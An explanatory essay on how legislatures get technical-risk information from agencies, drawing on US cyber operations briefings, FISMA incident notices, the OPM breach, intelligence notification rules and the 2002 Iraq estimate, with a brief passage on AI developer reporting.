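# What legislators can learn from periodic agency briefings on technical risk

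## What periodic agency briefings are and where knowledge is lost

A periodic briefing is an account that a government agency must give a legislative committee at fixed intervals, in person or in writing. Legislatures rely on these briefings in areas where few members can judge the risks themselves, such as attacks on computer networks, the work of intelligence services, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Most briefings are based on a reporting requirement, a provision of law that obliges an agency to send the legislature specified information by a set time. The United States Congress has written thousands of these requirements, and the American record is the fullest there is.

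The quarterly cyber operations briefing is a typical case. Section 484 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires quarterly briefings to the congressional defence committees on the military's operations in cyberspace. The briefers are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commander of US Cyber Command, which runs many of those operations, or people they send in their place. Congress set 1 March 2013 as the deadline for the first briefing. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that Mac Thornberry, who chaired the House subcommittee concerned, presented it to colleagues as similar to the counterterrorism updates they were already getting.

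Senators on the cybersecurity subcommittee receive the briefing in an afternoon session in a secure room in the Capitol Visitor Center, and it is not broadcast. The Senate Armed Services Committee's notice *To receive a briefing on Department of Defense cyber operations and readiness* lists an assistant secretary of defense and two brigadier generals as the briefers for the session on July to September 2025. All three are junior to the officials whom the law names. Briefers must bring a classified summary sheet, which the statute calls a "placemat", and an unclassified memorandum. Briefings can take place months after the events they describe. According to the Congressional Record's *Congressional Program Ahead* (2026), the subcommittee scheduled a single closed session on 13 May 2026 for the two quarters from July to December 2025, so the earliest operations on the agenda were ten months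 old.

After a briefing, a member can say very little about it. Elise Stefanik, as chair of a House subcommittee, said after one session, in a statement the committee published as *Stefanik on Quarterly Cyber Update*, that attendance was wide, that members heard a full update on cyber forces and current operations, and that they discussed how Cyber Command and the National Security Agency should relate to each other. She named no operation. Don Bacon, who chaired the House cyber subcommittee in 2025, confirmed in a public hearing that a halt in offensive operations against Russia had lasted one day, which was about as much as he could say, as The Record reported in *Key lawmaker says pause in offensive cyber operations against Russia lasted one day* (2025). A member in this position has listened to people who know the subject far better, and cannot ask an outside expert whether what they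 said sounds right. This lasting difference between what an agency knows and what its committee knows is usually called information asymmetry.

### The instruments a committee can choose from

An oral briefing is one way to get information from an agency. *Statutory Testimony Requirements* (Wilhelm, 2022), a study for the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, groups it with several others that differ in who hears the information and how much of it they can keep.

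Written reports are the most common form. They suit data and analysis too long to present aloud, and they draw on more of an agency's staff than the one or two people who would testify. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) distinguishes descriptions of what an agency has done from plans and from studies of a problem that nobody yet understands well. The distinction matters to whoever drafts the reporting requirement, because a committee can hold an agency to a plan with dates and measures a year later, whereas an agency can list its activities in a descriptive report without helping the reader understand the risk.

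Oral briefings take place in private or in a less formal setting. Their great advantage is that officials with detailed knowledge, who would rarely testify, can answer questions. Their weakness, Wilhelm observes, is that the law does not usually define what the agency must communicate. A committee that receives only an oral briefing also has little to compare with the next one, so it has good reason to demand a written document every time.

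An event notice is a report triggered by a specific event, such as a breach or a release, and due within hours or days. Notices reach a committee sooner than anything else but contain less information. They do not necessarily give Congress any power to stop what is happening. For example, the president must write to both houses 30 days before removing an inspector general (an official inside an agency who investigates it and reports both to its head and to Congress). The notice does not allow Congress to veto the removal, but it gives Congress a month to ask questions.

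At hearings, officials appear before the members themselves. They can discuss secrets if the hearing is closed. At a public hearing they speak on the record, and journalists and outside specialists can contradict them. Officials usually come because a committee invites them, but the committee can subpoena them if they refuse.

Congress occasionally passes laws that require officials to testify. Wilhelm found at least 30 such provisions, while the laws of the 2017–2018 Congress alone contain more than 3,300 reporting requirements of all kinds. The best-known provision followed a refusal in spring 2020, when the intelligence agencies declined to take part in the customary public hearings on their annual worldwide threat assessment. Congress responded by making the open hearing a legal duty. Officials seem to respect these provisions, since nine of the ten Wilhelm checked had testified during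 the Congress then sitting. But most of the provisions carry no penalty, so if an official firmly refuses, the committee has to return to negotiation and subpoenas. The hearings also take up members' time. Congress first required the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair to testify every quarter on pandemic lending, then cut this to twice a year and added an end date.

### How a requirement is made and how a report travels

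A reporting requirement is legally binding if Congress puts it in a statute, but not if a committee puts it only in the report that accompanies and explains a bill. Marchsteiner (2021) notes in *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?* that agencies may comply with committee requirements anyway, to stay on good terms with their committee of jurisdiction, the one with formal responsibility for them. Marchsteiner also notes that committee language becomes binding if the statute incorporates it by reference. A staffer who cannot get a requirement into the bill itself could instead try for a sentence in the bill that adopts the report's wording.

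Wherever it is written, a workable reporting requirement has to specify who reports to whom, on what, by when, and whether once or repeatedly. It may also specify what the agency must publish and how it should handle classified material. Some requirements come from a bargain. The Congressional Research Service notes that members who disagree about giving an agency a new power may agree to grant it if the agency has to report how it uses that power. These reports may have fewer readers than those a committee actively wanted.

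Agency staff begin by reading the law to find out what Congress has asked them to report. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy for Congressional Authorization and Appropriations Reporting Requirements* (2008) describes this process in unusual detail. The department's legislative affairs office and component organisations search each defence act, and the accompanying committee reports, for requests for reports. The legislative affairs office then assigns each request to a component, resolves disputes over who should write the report, and posts the assignment on a tracking system. The component drafts the report and, if it is late, logs an expected date. If a dispute over the assignment threatens the deadline, Congress may get an interim reply.

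Drafts then go through clearance. Some go to the department's security reviewers. Any draft that discusses pending legislation or recommends legislation goes on to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget. OMB's memorandum *Legislative Coordination and Clearance* (2025) requires agencies across government to submit testimony, and any report to Congress that contains legislative views, so that OMB can check them against administration policy and the budget. OMB also sends testimony to other affected agencies and settles their objections before the witness speaks. Its budget circular (OMB 2025) bars agencies from sharing their long-range estimates, or the budget justifications they gave OMB, outside the executive branch except by set procedures.

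Testimony therefore gives a committee a position that several offices have agreed on. It may be accurate, but it can omit the specialist's doubts and any hint that the agency asked for more money than the president proposed. Drafters can ask for findings of fact in a separate document from recommendations, since the recommendations trigger OMB review. The Department of Defense exempts its inspector general from these reviews, which is one reason an inspector general's report is useful.

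Agencies can slow independent audits too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, gives them time to comment on a draft, usually 30 days for the Defense Department. GAO (2025) found that the department's average time to comment grew by about 23 per cent between December 2022 and November 2024, and that some audits reached Congress late because of delays in commenting.

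A report that the law addresses to a named committee may go straight there, and Marchsteiner found no standard process for this. A report addressed to Congress as a whole goes to the Speaker's office in the House and usually to the vice president's office in the Senate. Each chamber's parliamentarian picks a committee, a clerk enters a short abstract in the Congressional Record, and the report goes to that committee. Neither office keeps a copy, and in the House the paper original may be the only one the chamber has. Each committee files what it receives in its own way. Staff generally read the reports first, and what members learn often depends on what staff choose to show them.

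In December 2022, Congress tried to improve how agencies file mandated reports by passing a law that requires them to send the reports to the Government Publishing Office. The office then posts them on a public website, according to the Law Library of Congress's *A Primer on Congressionally Mandated Reports and How to Find Them*. The Congressional Data Coalition, in *Who is complying with the CMRA?* (2026), counted 3,297 reporting mandates in the House Clerk's official list and 1,057 reports on the website, but could match only 266 of the mandates to at least one report. Agencies are not necessarily ignoring the rest, because some mandates fall outside the law and a report missing from the website may still have reached its committee. The official list is also incomplete, since 395 of the posted reports matched nothing in it. Nobody else is keeping a reliable record of which reports an agency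 owes a committee, so the committee's staff have to keep one themselves.

### Four places where knowledge is lost

Knowledge about a risk can be lost at four points before a member of Congress acts on it. The agency may never have learned the fact. It may have known but not told Congress. It may have told Congress, but not the people there who needed to know. Or those people may have received the information but not understood or used it. Committees do well to work out which of these happened before they act, because they tend to respond to all four by asking for another briefing, which often addresses none of them.

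Intruders copied records from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, for months before anyone there noticed. Even candid briefers could not have mentioned the theft during that time. When an agency doesn't know about a problem, sharper questions from legislators do little more than reveal that it doesn't know. Legislators can help more by passing a law that gives the agency a way to find out, such as inspectors or a requirement that others report to it.

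Agencies sometimes withhold information openly. After that breach, which affected more than 22 million people, Federal News Network reported that the personnel agency, the Department of Homeland Security and OMB all pulled out of a House Armed Services Committee meeting when they learned that it would be on the record and transcribed. Perhaps more often, officials answer the question in the statute precisely and on time, but its wording narrowly excludes what the committee most needed to hear.

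Knowledge can also reach the legislature without reaching the members who need it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Worried by CYBERCOM Firings, Lawmakers Dig Into Hiring Challenges*, Bacon described the one-day pause when he interrupted Eugene Vindman, who had been pressing two officials about operations against Russia that both declined to discuss in public. Bacon had received a classified briefing, while Vindman and everyone watching got only a sentence. Secrecy rules obviously cause this kind of loss, but so does jurisdiction, when the committee that hears about a danger is not the one that writes the relevant law or controls the money.

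The last loss of knowledge is the most awkward for legislators because they cause it themselves. Before the Senate voted in October 2002 to authorise war in Iraq, only a handful of senators read the full classified intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons, although all of them could have. Even a member who reads a technical finding may remember the number and miss the condition attached to it.

Briefings on AI add a step between the people who know the facts and the legislators. The officers who brief on cyber operations work for the organisations that carried those operations out, whereas most of the facts about AI start inside the private companies that develop the models. Their staff know what went into a model, which tests they ran and which results worried them. The agency, in the American case chiefly the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, more recently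 CAISSI), learns what developers tell it and what it can discover from the access they give it. Information therefore passes from developer to agency to committee to member, and a reporting requirement addressed to the agency does not bind the developer.

Each of the four losses can also happen earlier, before the agency learns of a risk. Suppose that a new model can find exploitable flaws in the software that runs water systems. Its developer may not know, because testers see only the abilities they manage to bring out. If the developer does know, it may have no duty to tell the government, may tell an office other than the one that briefs the committee, or may send a table of scores that the agency's staff cannot interpret. In each case, the agency can appear on schedule, truthfully describe everything it has, and still leave members believing that no such model exists. Anyone writing a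 briefing requirement for AI has to decide what the agency may demand from developers before deciding what it must tell the committee.

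## Setting the content and the timetable: the record in cyber security

A reporting requirement can leave out a subject by accident. By January 2011 the Senate Armed Services Committee had noticed that a classified quarterly report on the military's clandestine activities did not cover cyber operations. It raised this with Michael Vickers, a Pentagon official awaiting confirmation as under secretary for intelligence. Vickers replied that the law called for a report on clandestine human intelligence (spying by people) and did not list cyber activity. According to Salon's *Senators say military cyber ops not reported* (2011), an Associated Press story, he promised to include cyber activity if confirmed. The committee was relying on his promise for information it had expected to receive by law.

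### What a drafter has to settle

A drafter has to decide who reports to whom, on what, and when. *Strategies for Identifying Reporting Requirements and Submitted Reporting to Congress* (Marchsteiner, 2021) distinguishes between reports due on a single date, at a regular interval, or after an event that triggers the duty. The drafter also has to list the contents in detail and choose an end date for the reporting duty.

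A reporting requirement probably fails most easily when it is vague about what the report must contain. One yearly report on hacking tools avoids this problem. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the directors of the CIA and the National Security Agency must report every software flaw or hacking tool that they bought through a foreign dealer. For each purchase they must give the date, the cost, the dealer, the country of origin and an estimate of when the agencies could use it, so a general account of the programme would not be enough. Congress also set an end date, requiring the report annually "through 2026".

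### How one sentence grew

In May 2011 the House Armed Services Committee proposed quarterly cyber briefings in a clause that would also have confirmed the Pentagon's authority to run clandestine operations in cyberspace. The blog post *Congress to DOD* (emptywheel, 2011) reproduces the committee's reasoning that such operations were sensitive, had little historical precedent and needed "more rigorous oversight".

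The briefing requirement became law in January 2013 as a single sentence in section 484 of Title 10. The U.S. Code's *Quarterly cyber operations briefings* (2013) required the Secretary of Defense to brief the two Armed Services committees each quarter on "all offensive and significant defensive military operations in cyberspace" during the previous quarter. A subcommittee had drafted the sentence in April 2012. Its summary for members, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 4310—FY13 National Defense Authorization Bill* (2012), understated the requirement by describing briefings on "significant" operations, although the text covered every offensive operation.

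The 2013 sentence specified who would brief whom, how often, and what period each briefing would cover. It let the briefers decide how much to say about each operation and did not require them to leave any documents.

Congress first amended the briefing requirement in December 2017. U.S. Congress' *H.R. 2810* replaced the two Armed Services committees with the "congressional defense committees", a term that also covers the Appropriations committees, which control the money. As amended, the U.S. Code also required a separate account for each military command, covering the operations it had carried out and any hostile cyber activity directed at it, and an overview of the legal authority for the operations. The change suggests that members had been hearing about the department as a whole and could not tell which command had done what, or under what legal authority. Federal Times' *Quarterly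 cyber briefings part of maturing cyber command* (2017) reported that regional commands were starting to use cyber operations in their ordinary campaigns and that the legal framework was still new.

Congress took longer to explicitly close the gap that Vickers had pointed out. In August 2018, more than seven years after the exchange with him, it wrote into a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code that the quarterly briefing had to include clandestine operations. In December 2019 it added the readiness of the Cyber Mission Force, the teams that carry out these operations, and required measures common to all the military services. Before that, briefers could describe what the teams had done without revealing whether they had enough trained people, and each service could judge its teams by its own standard.

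The present text dates from January 2021, when Congress rewrote the whole section. The U.S. Code now requires three named officials to give the briefings, in place of the Secretary of Defense, who could have sent anyone, and mentions clandestine activities in the opening sentence. It adds a separate account of defensive operations, the main challenges posed by adversaries, and any presidential directives or delegations of authority since the last briefing. It also requires the classified placemat and the unclassified memorandum. Apparently, the committees had been meeting briefers who could not speak for both policy and operations, and had received nothing in writing.

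The rewrite also lost some coverage. The 2017 list covered hostile activity against each command, whereas the present list covers the defensive operations that the military carried out. An attack that nobody tried to stop therefore fits the new wording less well. The placemat has to summarise operations, legal authority and readiness but not the challenges from adversaries, so briefers may give the classified detail on those challenges only orally.

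The section also sets no deadline for holding the briefing after a quarter ends. That may be why a session in May 2026 covered operations from the previous July. A drafter can prevent this delay with a phrase like "not later than 45 days after the end of each quarter". As of January 2026, the U.S. Code listed no amendment to the section after 2021, so the deadline was still missing.

Congress sometimes makes agency briefings less frequent. In December 2024 it changed the Pentagon's counterterrorism briefing from monthly to quarterly, and widened it to cover irregular warfare and other sensitive activities. Quarterly briefings may suit military operations better than AI, because officials can describe an operation accurately long afterwards, while AI test results can go out of date within months.

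### Notices after an event

A quarterly briefing is too infrequent to alert a committee promptly to a new event, so Congress also required notice of individual sensitive military cyber operations in the 2017 act that expanded the briefing. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after such an operation.

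The definition of "sensitive" determines which operations the committees hear about. The target must be a foreign terrorist organisation or a country, and the United States must not be in publicly acknowledged hostilities with it. Officials must also have rated the operation medium or high on at least one of several measures, including collateral effects, political retaliation and the chance of unintended detection. The secretary can add other operations against such targets. Actual damage can trigger the notice even if officials expected none. Covert action is exempt, as are training exercises to which the affected countries consent. As worded, the section also excludes operations against criminal gangs with no connection to a state.

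So the notice quickly alerts legislators to a single risky operation if its planners judged the risk correctly. It doesn't show when a run of small operations adds up to a campaign, which the quarterly briefing should reveal. Legislators therefore need both, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2500—FY20 National Defense* (2019) proposes changes to both in adjacent sections.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) covers attacks on the government's own computers. An agency must notify several congressional committees within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a "major incident" has occurred, and must send more information later. The seven days start when officials reach that conclusion, which may be long after the intrusion began. Congress left the definition of a major incident to the Office of Management and Budget, which includes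 incidents likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public confidence, and any breach of the personal data of at least 100,000 people. Congress gets the seven-day notice of a smaller breach only if officials consider it harmful enough on other grounds.

FISMA also requires annual reports, which include the smaller incidents. Each agency reports to its congressional committees, its inspector general or an outside auditor evaluates its security, and OMB sends Congress a government-wide summary by 1 March. Agencies recorded 32,211 incidents in fiscal year 2023, of which 11 were major. Sending Congress urgent notice of only those 11 may be sensible, since many incidents are minor. The total is hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more attacks or better detection. OMB's summary for that year became public in June 2024, three months after it was due.

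Event notices also depend on reporting inside the agency, because officials cannot notify Congress of an incident they have not heard about. GAO found in November 2022 that the Defense Department could not always show that it had told its own leaders about critical cyber incidents.

Some triggers give officials even more discretion. A 2019 law on election interference requires a briefing within 14 days after the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI director and the homeland security secretary jointly determine that a significant foreign intrusion or influence campaign has occurred. They must also attribute it with moderate or high confidence. If one of them lacks that confidence, the 14 days do not begin. Legislators who want earlier warning could require officials to report suspected intrusions, state their level of confidence and explain any disagreement.

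Briefings can also be delayed when their start date depends on another event. A 2022 law requires a monthly briefing to congressional leaders on cyber incidents that companies report to the government. According to the U.S. Code, the first is due within 60 days after a rule on company reporting takes effect. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and without the rule the law did not require anyone to start briefing. Congress could have set a fixed start date and required briefings on whatever the agency already knew.

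### The directive that members could not read

In 2018 the Trump administration adopted National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), an important document for any committee overseeing cyber operations abroad. It set out how officials approve these operations, both offensive and defensive. It replaced an Obama-era process that, according to C4ISRNET, required the president's approval for operations outside US networks.

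In February 2019 Adam Smith and Mac Thornberry, the chairman and senior Republican of the House Armed Services Committee, wrote to the president to ask for the memorandum. The leaders of the relevant subcommittee, Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik, also signed the letter. Thornberry pointed out that the Obama administration had shared its equivalent rules. That July he announced that the White House counsel had agreed to follow this precedent, but members still did not see the memorandum. Congress then used the defence act signed in December 2019 to demand the document within 30 days. House members read it in March 2020. Langevin put the wait at over 17 months.

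The law required quarterly briefings throughout this period, and since 2017 it had required them to cover the legal authority for operations. Officials could discuss that authority without showing members the document that governed it. The 2021 rewrite's line on presidential directives and delegations looks like a response, but it requires only an "update". A committee that wants the directive itself should require a copy.

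Despite the struggle over the memorandum, reading it left Langevin "more confident that the necessary checks are in place". The administration could have earned some of that trust much sooner if it had been less secretive. MeriTalk reports that the same defence act also required a written summary, by 1 March, of all named military cyber operations in the previous calendar year. Langevin wanted measures of success beyond the number of operations, because a committee cannot judge from a count whether the operations worked or made matters worse.

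### The warnings before the personnel office breach

Members could not read NSPM-13, but warnings about the Office of Personnel Management were available for years, and Congress and the agency did too little with them. The office's inspector general audited its computer security annually under FISMA and its predecessor, and from fiscal year 2007 reported a "material weakness", the most serious kind of finding, in its security management. In November 2014 the inspector general reported that 11 of the office's 47 major systems lacked a valid security authorisation, the formal decision that a system is safe enough to run. The audit recommended that the director, Katherine Archuleta, consider shutting those systems down, but she kept them running.

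According to a September 2016 report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, intruders already inside the Office of Personnel Management's network took files from background investigations for security clearances in the summer of 2014 and personnel records that December. The office discovered the theft in April 2015, and its director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned in July.

Shutting down the systems in November could not have protected the files already taken, and it would have disrupted work that federal employees depended on. The better chance to prevent the theft was in the earlier years, when the audits kept describing similar weaknesses. Repetition may have made them less alarming. The 2014 audit even downgraded the finding on security management to a "significant deficiency", because the auditors thought the office's planned reorganisation was promising.

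The wording of the warnings was another difficulty, because saying that a system lacks a valid authorisation makes the problem sound like paperwork. A committee would probably have reacted differently if told that the office could not show it was protecting the private histories of millions of people with security clearances. Legislators can require an agency to state plainly, for every serious recommendation still open after a year, what could happen if it remains open, who decided not to act, and why.

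### Written reports and oral briefings

Agencies often prefer to brief in person, and Congress sometimes agrees. A 2019 law required the Director of National Intelligence to send the intelligence committees a yearly report on foreign threats to sensitive research at universities. In December 2024 Congress amended the law, replacing "report" with "briefing" and "submit" with "provide". The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) lists this change under the heading "Repeal of report", but the Director must still inform the committees.

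The required contents did not change, and they suit a document much better than a conversation. The U.S. Code still requires lists of sensitive research subjects, threatening foreign entities, and attempts to pressure universities, along with recommendations. The director must still notify the committees within 30 days of a change to either of the first two lists, so a committee may now learn of a change to a list it does not have. One stated purpose of the law was to give universities more complete information, but they cannot attend a closed briefing.

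A briefing still allows live questions, and officials may be franker about uncertain intelligence when they do not have to defend every sentence in writing. A written report also takes longer to clear. The present version of section 484 combines a briefing with two short documents. When a report mixes secret and harmless material, the U.S. Code usually calls for an unclassified report that "may include a classified annex", which only cleared readers see. If Congress makes the unclassified text optional too, it should expect the whole report to be secret.

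### Late, missing and outdated reports

The gaps in the House's official list of required reports are partly intentional. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements* (2024) notes that the list, which the House has kept since 1822, covers only reports to Congress as a whole. The Section 484 briefings go to committees, so the list would not include them.

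The 2022 law on publishing mandated reports gives staff a partial check on whether agencies report on time. The Government Publishing Office must maintain a table showing which reports arrived on time and which arrived late, and anyone can download it for each Congress. The agencies supply the due dates themselves, and the table covers only reports they have submitted, so a report that never arrived does not count as late. The table is still worth consulting before setting a deadline, since an agency that usually files months late is unlikely to submit a new report on time.

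Agencies have a fair complaint about the number of reports they must write, since each new requirement can occupy specialists who would otherwise be working on the risk itself. Under a process dating from 2011, agencies identify reports they consider outdated or duplicative and consult the committees, and the president can propose changes after OMB has reviewed the list. Bills in the 2023–2024 Congress would have put the proposals in each agency's budget documents, where its own committees would be more likely to see them. The bills would also have required agencies to publish a list of the recurring reports they had "submitted". The Congressional Research Service observed that this wording might exclude reports an agency was failing to send, which are the ones a committee most needs to find.

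The intelligence committees have a better list. Since December 2023 the Director of National Intelligence has had to send them an annual list of every report the director's office must submit. It gives the law that requires each report, whether the requirement has an end date, and whether the director wants it repealed. An agency may well propose to drop a report that embarrasses it, but the committee can at least see that proposal alongside the other reports it is due to receive.

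Congress adds reports faster than it removes them. The intelligence act of December 2024 repealed three reporting requirements outright, covering foreign investment risks, loan repayment and staff departures. Twelve of its other sections have headings about a report or an assessment, though many of these are probably due only once. The following year's act, published by the Senate Intelligence Committee, again includes a section modifying and repealing reports, and the House of Representatives version had a section on "outdated or unnecessary" requirements.

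Cutting a regular report can be a mistake when its subject is about to change. In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Congress removed a yearly update on foreign governments' use of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio and video made with AI. Congress still required notice of foreign attempts to use deepfakes against American elections, so the committees would hear about individual attacks, but they lost the regular account of how the threat was developing. Setting an end date for a report has a similar weakness if nobody reviews the report before it expires. Congress could require the agency to state, a year before the end date, what information the committee would lose.

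### A public assessment every year: the Netherlands

The Dutch government gives its parliament much of this information in public. The National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security publishes the annual Cyber Security Assessment Netherlands with the National Cyber Security Centre, and the justice minister sends it to the House of Representatives. The series began in 2011. Each assessment covers what the country needs to protect, who threatens it and how well it could withstand an attack.

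A member of any Dutch committee can read the assessment, show it to a specialist and compare it with last year's, but American members can do none of this with a classified placemat. They do get a public statement from Cyber Command each year. The most recent, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026), reviews the command's accomplishments in 2025 and its plans for 2026. But a commander's account of accomplishments is less useful for judging risk than an assessment of national weaknesses.

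The Dutch assessment cannot describe secret operations, it comes out only once a year, and as a national overview it will rarely reveal that a particular office has ignored its auditors. It works best as a public baseline, with notices and closed briefings to cover what it leaves out.

### A draft that uses this record

An American committee could combine these instruments in a single requirement for an agency that oversees a technical risk:

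> Within 45 days after the end of each quarter, the Director, or a deputy with authority to answer for the agency, shall brief the committees. At least five days before the briefing, the Director shall submit a written report that lists (1) each serious incident that the agency learned of during the quarter, whether or not anyone responded to it, with the date it began and the date the agency learned of it; (2) each new directive or change of legal authority, with a copy; (3) each serious audit recommendation open for more than a year, the harm that could follow, and the official who decided not to act; and (4) each important question that the agency could not answer, and the reason. The report shall be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and the Director shall publish the unclassified part within 30 days. This requirement ends after five years. One year before it ends, the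 Director shall report what information the committees would stop receiving.

The five days give staff time to read the report and prepare questions. From the two dates in the first item, the committee can work out how long the agency takes to notice trouble, which it could not learn from a count of incidents. Officials are most likely to resist the fourth item, because it records what they do not know, and the committee may have to accept some of it in the annex. Urgent incidents would still need a separate notice within days. All this takes staff time, so the committee should look for an old report it can drop.

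## Choosing who is told: the record in intelligence

A reporting requirement usually names "the committees" as its recipients but leaves open how many members hear the information, whether their staff can attend, and whether anyone can share it. Congress has fought over these questions longest with the intelligence agencies. It has imposed on them perhaps the broadest reporting duty in American law, but has also let the president limit the audience to eight people.

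### A broad duty with a qualification

Before the mid-1970s a few senior chairmen controlled what Congress heard about intelligence, and they rarely asked for much. *Sharing Secrets With Lawmakers* (Snider, 1997), a CIA-published study, quotes an official from the period who recalled that "we practically had to beg them to hold hearings". Senator Leverett Saltonstall, a former chairman of the Armed Services Committee, told colleagues in 1956 that he would rather not know about some subjects. After investigations of the agencies in 1975 and 1976, each chamber set up a permanent intelligence committee.

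The president must now keep these two committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the president must also promptly report illegal activities and any corrective action. The committees have no power to approve or reject an operation, but officials cannot cite the law as grounds for withholding information from them as an unauthorised disclosure.

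Other sections weaken the duty. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* and *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* both require agencies to report only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, or "other exceptionally sensitive matters". Agencies can cite this phrase to hold information back, though committees can cite the ban on withholding to request it.

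In practice, the agency usually decides what to report. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that a directive leaves each agency to determine which of its activities are significant enough. The agency then generally has 14 days from its own final determination to notify the committees. It is worth copying the rule that a report on a significant planned activity or intelligence failure must be in writing and must explain why the matter is significant as well as state the facts.

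A duty to keep a committee "currently" informed also has no due date, so the committee can rarely show that the agency missed a deadline. Congress has added a timetable for controlled access programmes, which limit especially sensitive information to an approved list of people. The Director of National Intelligence must brief the intelligence and appropriations committees and the chambers' leaders on each programme at least twice a year. Agencies must notify the same committees and leaders before creating a new programme and, since December 2024, cannot spend money on it until they have done so.

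In 2016 the House also used funding as leverage, passing an intelligence bill that held back $20 million until the Pentagon certified that it was following the notification rules. The Cipher Brief reported that the House Intelligence Committee had complained that the military was labeling secret intelligence-gathering as preparation for combat, which kept the committee from seeing it.

### Notice to eight leaders

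The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces the law allowing the narrower form of notice to the failed attempt in April 1980 to rescue American hostages in Iran. President Carter had not told the intelligence committees beforehand because he feared disclosure. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

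The law applies to covert actions, which are operations meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president normally reports each one to both intelligence committees before it starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president can instead tell only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the leaders of the two parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

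Congress tightened the rules in 2010. The president must now explain the restriction in writing to the eight members. Within 180 days, the president must either open the matter to both committees or send the eight members new reasons for keeping it closed. Other committee members must receive a general description, and the president must record who learned of the action and when. But only the eight receive the reasons for continued secrecy, so other committee members cannot judge whether those reasons are good.

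A still smaller group, the "Gang of Four", hears about sensitive activities that are not covert actions. It consists of the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. No statute provides for it, and observers have described its early briefings as oral and often cursory.

Critics of these restricted briefings complain that members cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they heard with committee colleagues. Supporters reply that the eight can object directly to the president or try to cut off funding. Congress refills a CIA reserve fund every year, and new covert actions generally draw on it. But the eight would have to persuade their colleagues to cut the fund, and those colleagues would not know what it was paying for.

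The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight to decide when to tell the full committees, under procedures that the committees would write. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in either committee's rules. Any existing practice had apparently come from the executive branch, so Congress had left the agencies to set the conditions for its own members.

### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

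Every member of Congress could read the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, so restricted access was not the main problem with it. Senate Intelligence Committee members asked for the estimate in September 2002, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks. The CIA released a public paper on the same subject on 4 October. The House voted to authorise war on 10 October, and the Senate on 11 October.

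The agencies disagreed with each other in the classified estimate, but readers of the public paper learned little about it.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | The State Department's intelligence bureau found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons | No mention of this dissent; all experts supposedly agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons |
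| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" unnamed specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence disputed that their main purpose was to deliver chemical or biological weapons | No mention of this dissent |
| Chemical stockpile | A figure in tonnes, with an admission that analysts had little specific information | A rough figure without the admission |

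The public paper also omitted phrases such as "we judge", which had marked statements as opinions. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that dropping the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. Members who could not discuss the classified version had little chance of correcting the public paper.

Few members knew of the difference. The Washington Post reported in 2004, citing the congressional aides who guarded the copies, that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary. Members had to read the full 92-page estimate in a secure room, without their staff. The summary mentioned the main disagreements, but the State Department's view that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" appeared in an annex, far from the passage it contradicted.

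A careful reader would have learned that the specialists best qualified to assess the tubes doubted the most alarming explanation for them. Even reading every page would not have revealed that Iraq had no stockpiles. The Senate committee found that most of the main judgments went further than the underlying intelligence.

Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, pressed the CIA to declassify more of the estimate, and on 7 October it released some further passages. They included the judgment that Iraq then appeared to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. Graham voted against the war. The agency's quick release shows that it could have safely published the passage three days earlier.

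### The CIA interrogation programme

The CIA began using what it called "enhanced" interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, on a detainee in August 2002. It told the leaders of the intelligence committees about the techniques that September. The other members of the Senate committee had no access to this information until the CIA briefed them on 6 September 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then the agency had already taken custody of 117 of the 119 people it is known to have held.

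Officials later disagreed about the legal basis for telling so few people. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Dennis Blair told the Senate before becoming Director of National Intelligence that the programme was not a covert action, so the rule allowing notice to only eight leaders should not have applied. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, gave a conflicting account.

There was no reliable record of the briefings either. In 2009 the CIA released a list of the dates on which it said it had briefed members. Graham checked it against the notebooks in which he logged his daily activities and found that three of the four briefings listed for him had not taken place. The agency conceded the error. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, disputed the CIA's account of what it had told her in September 2002. With no agreed minutes, outsiders could not establish who was right.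 The 2010 requirement to record who receives a restricted notice, and when, fixes the problem with the dates but does not cover what the briefer said.

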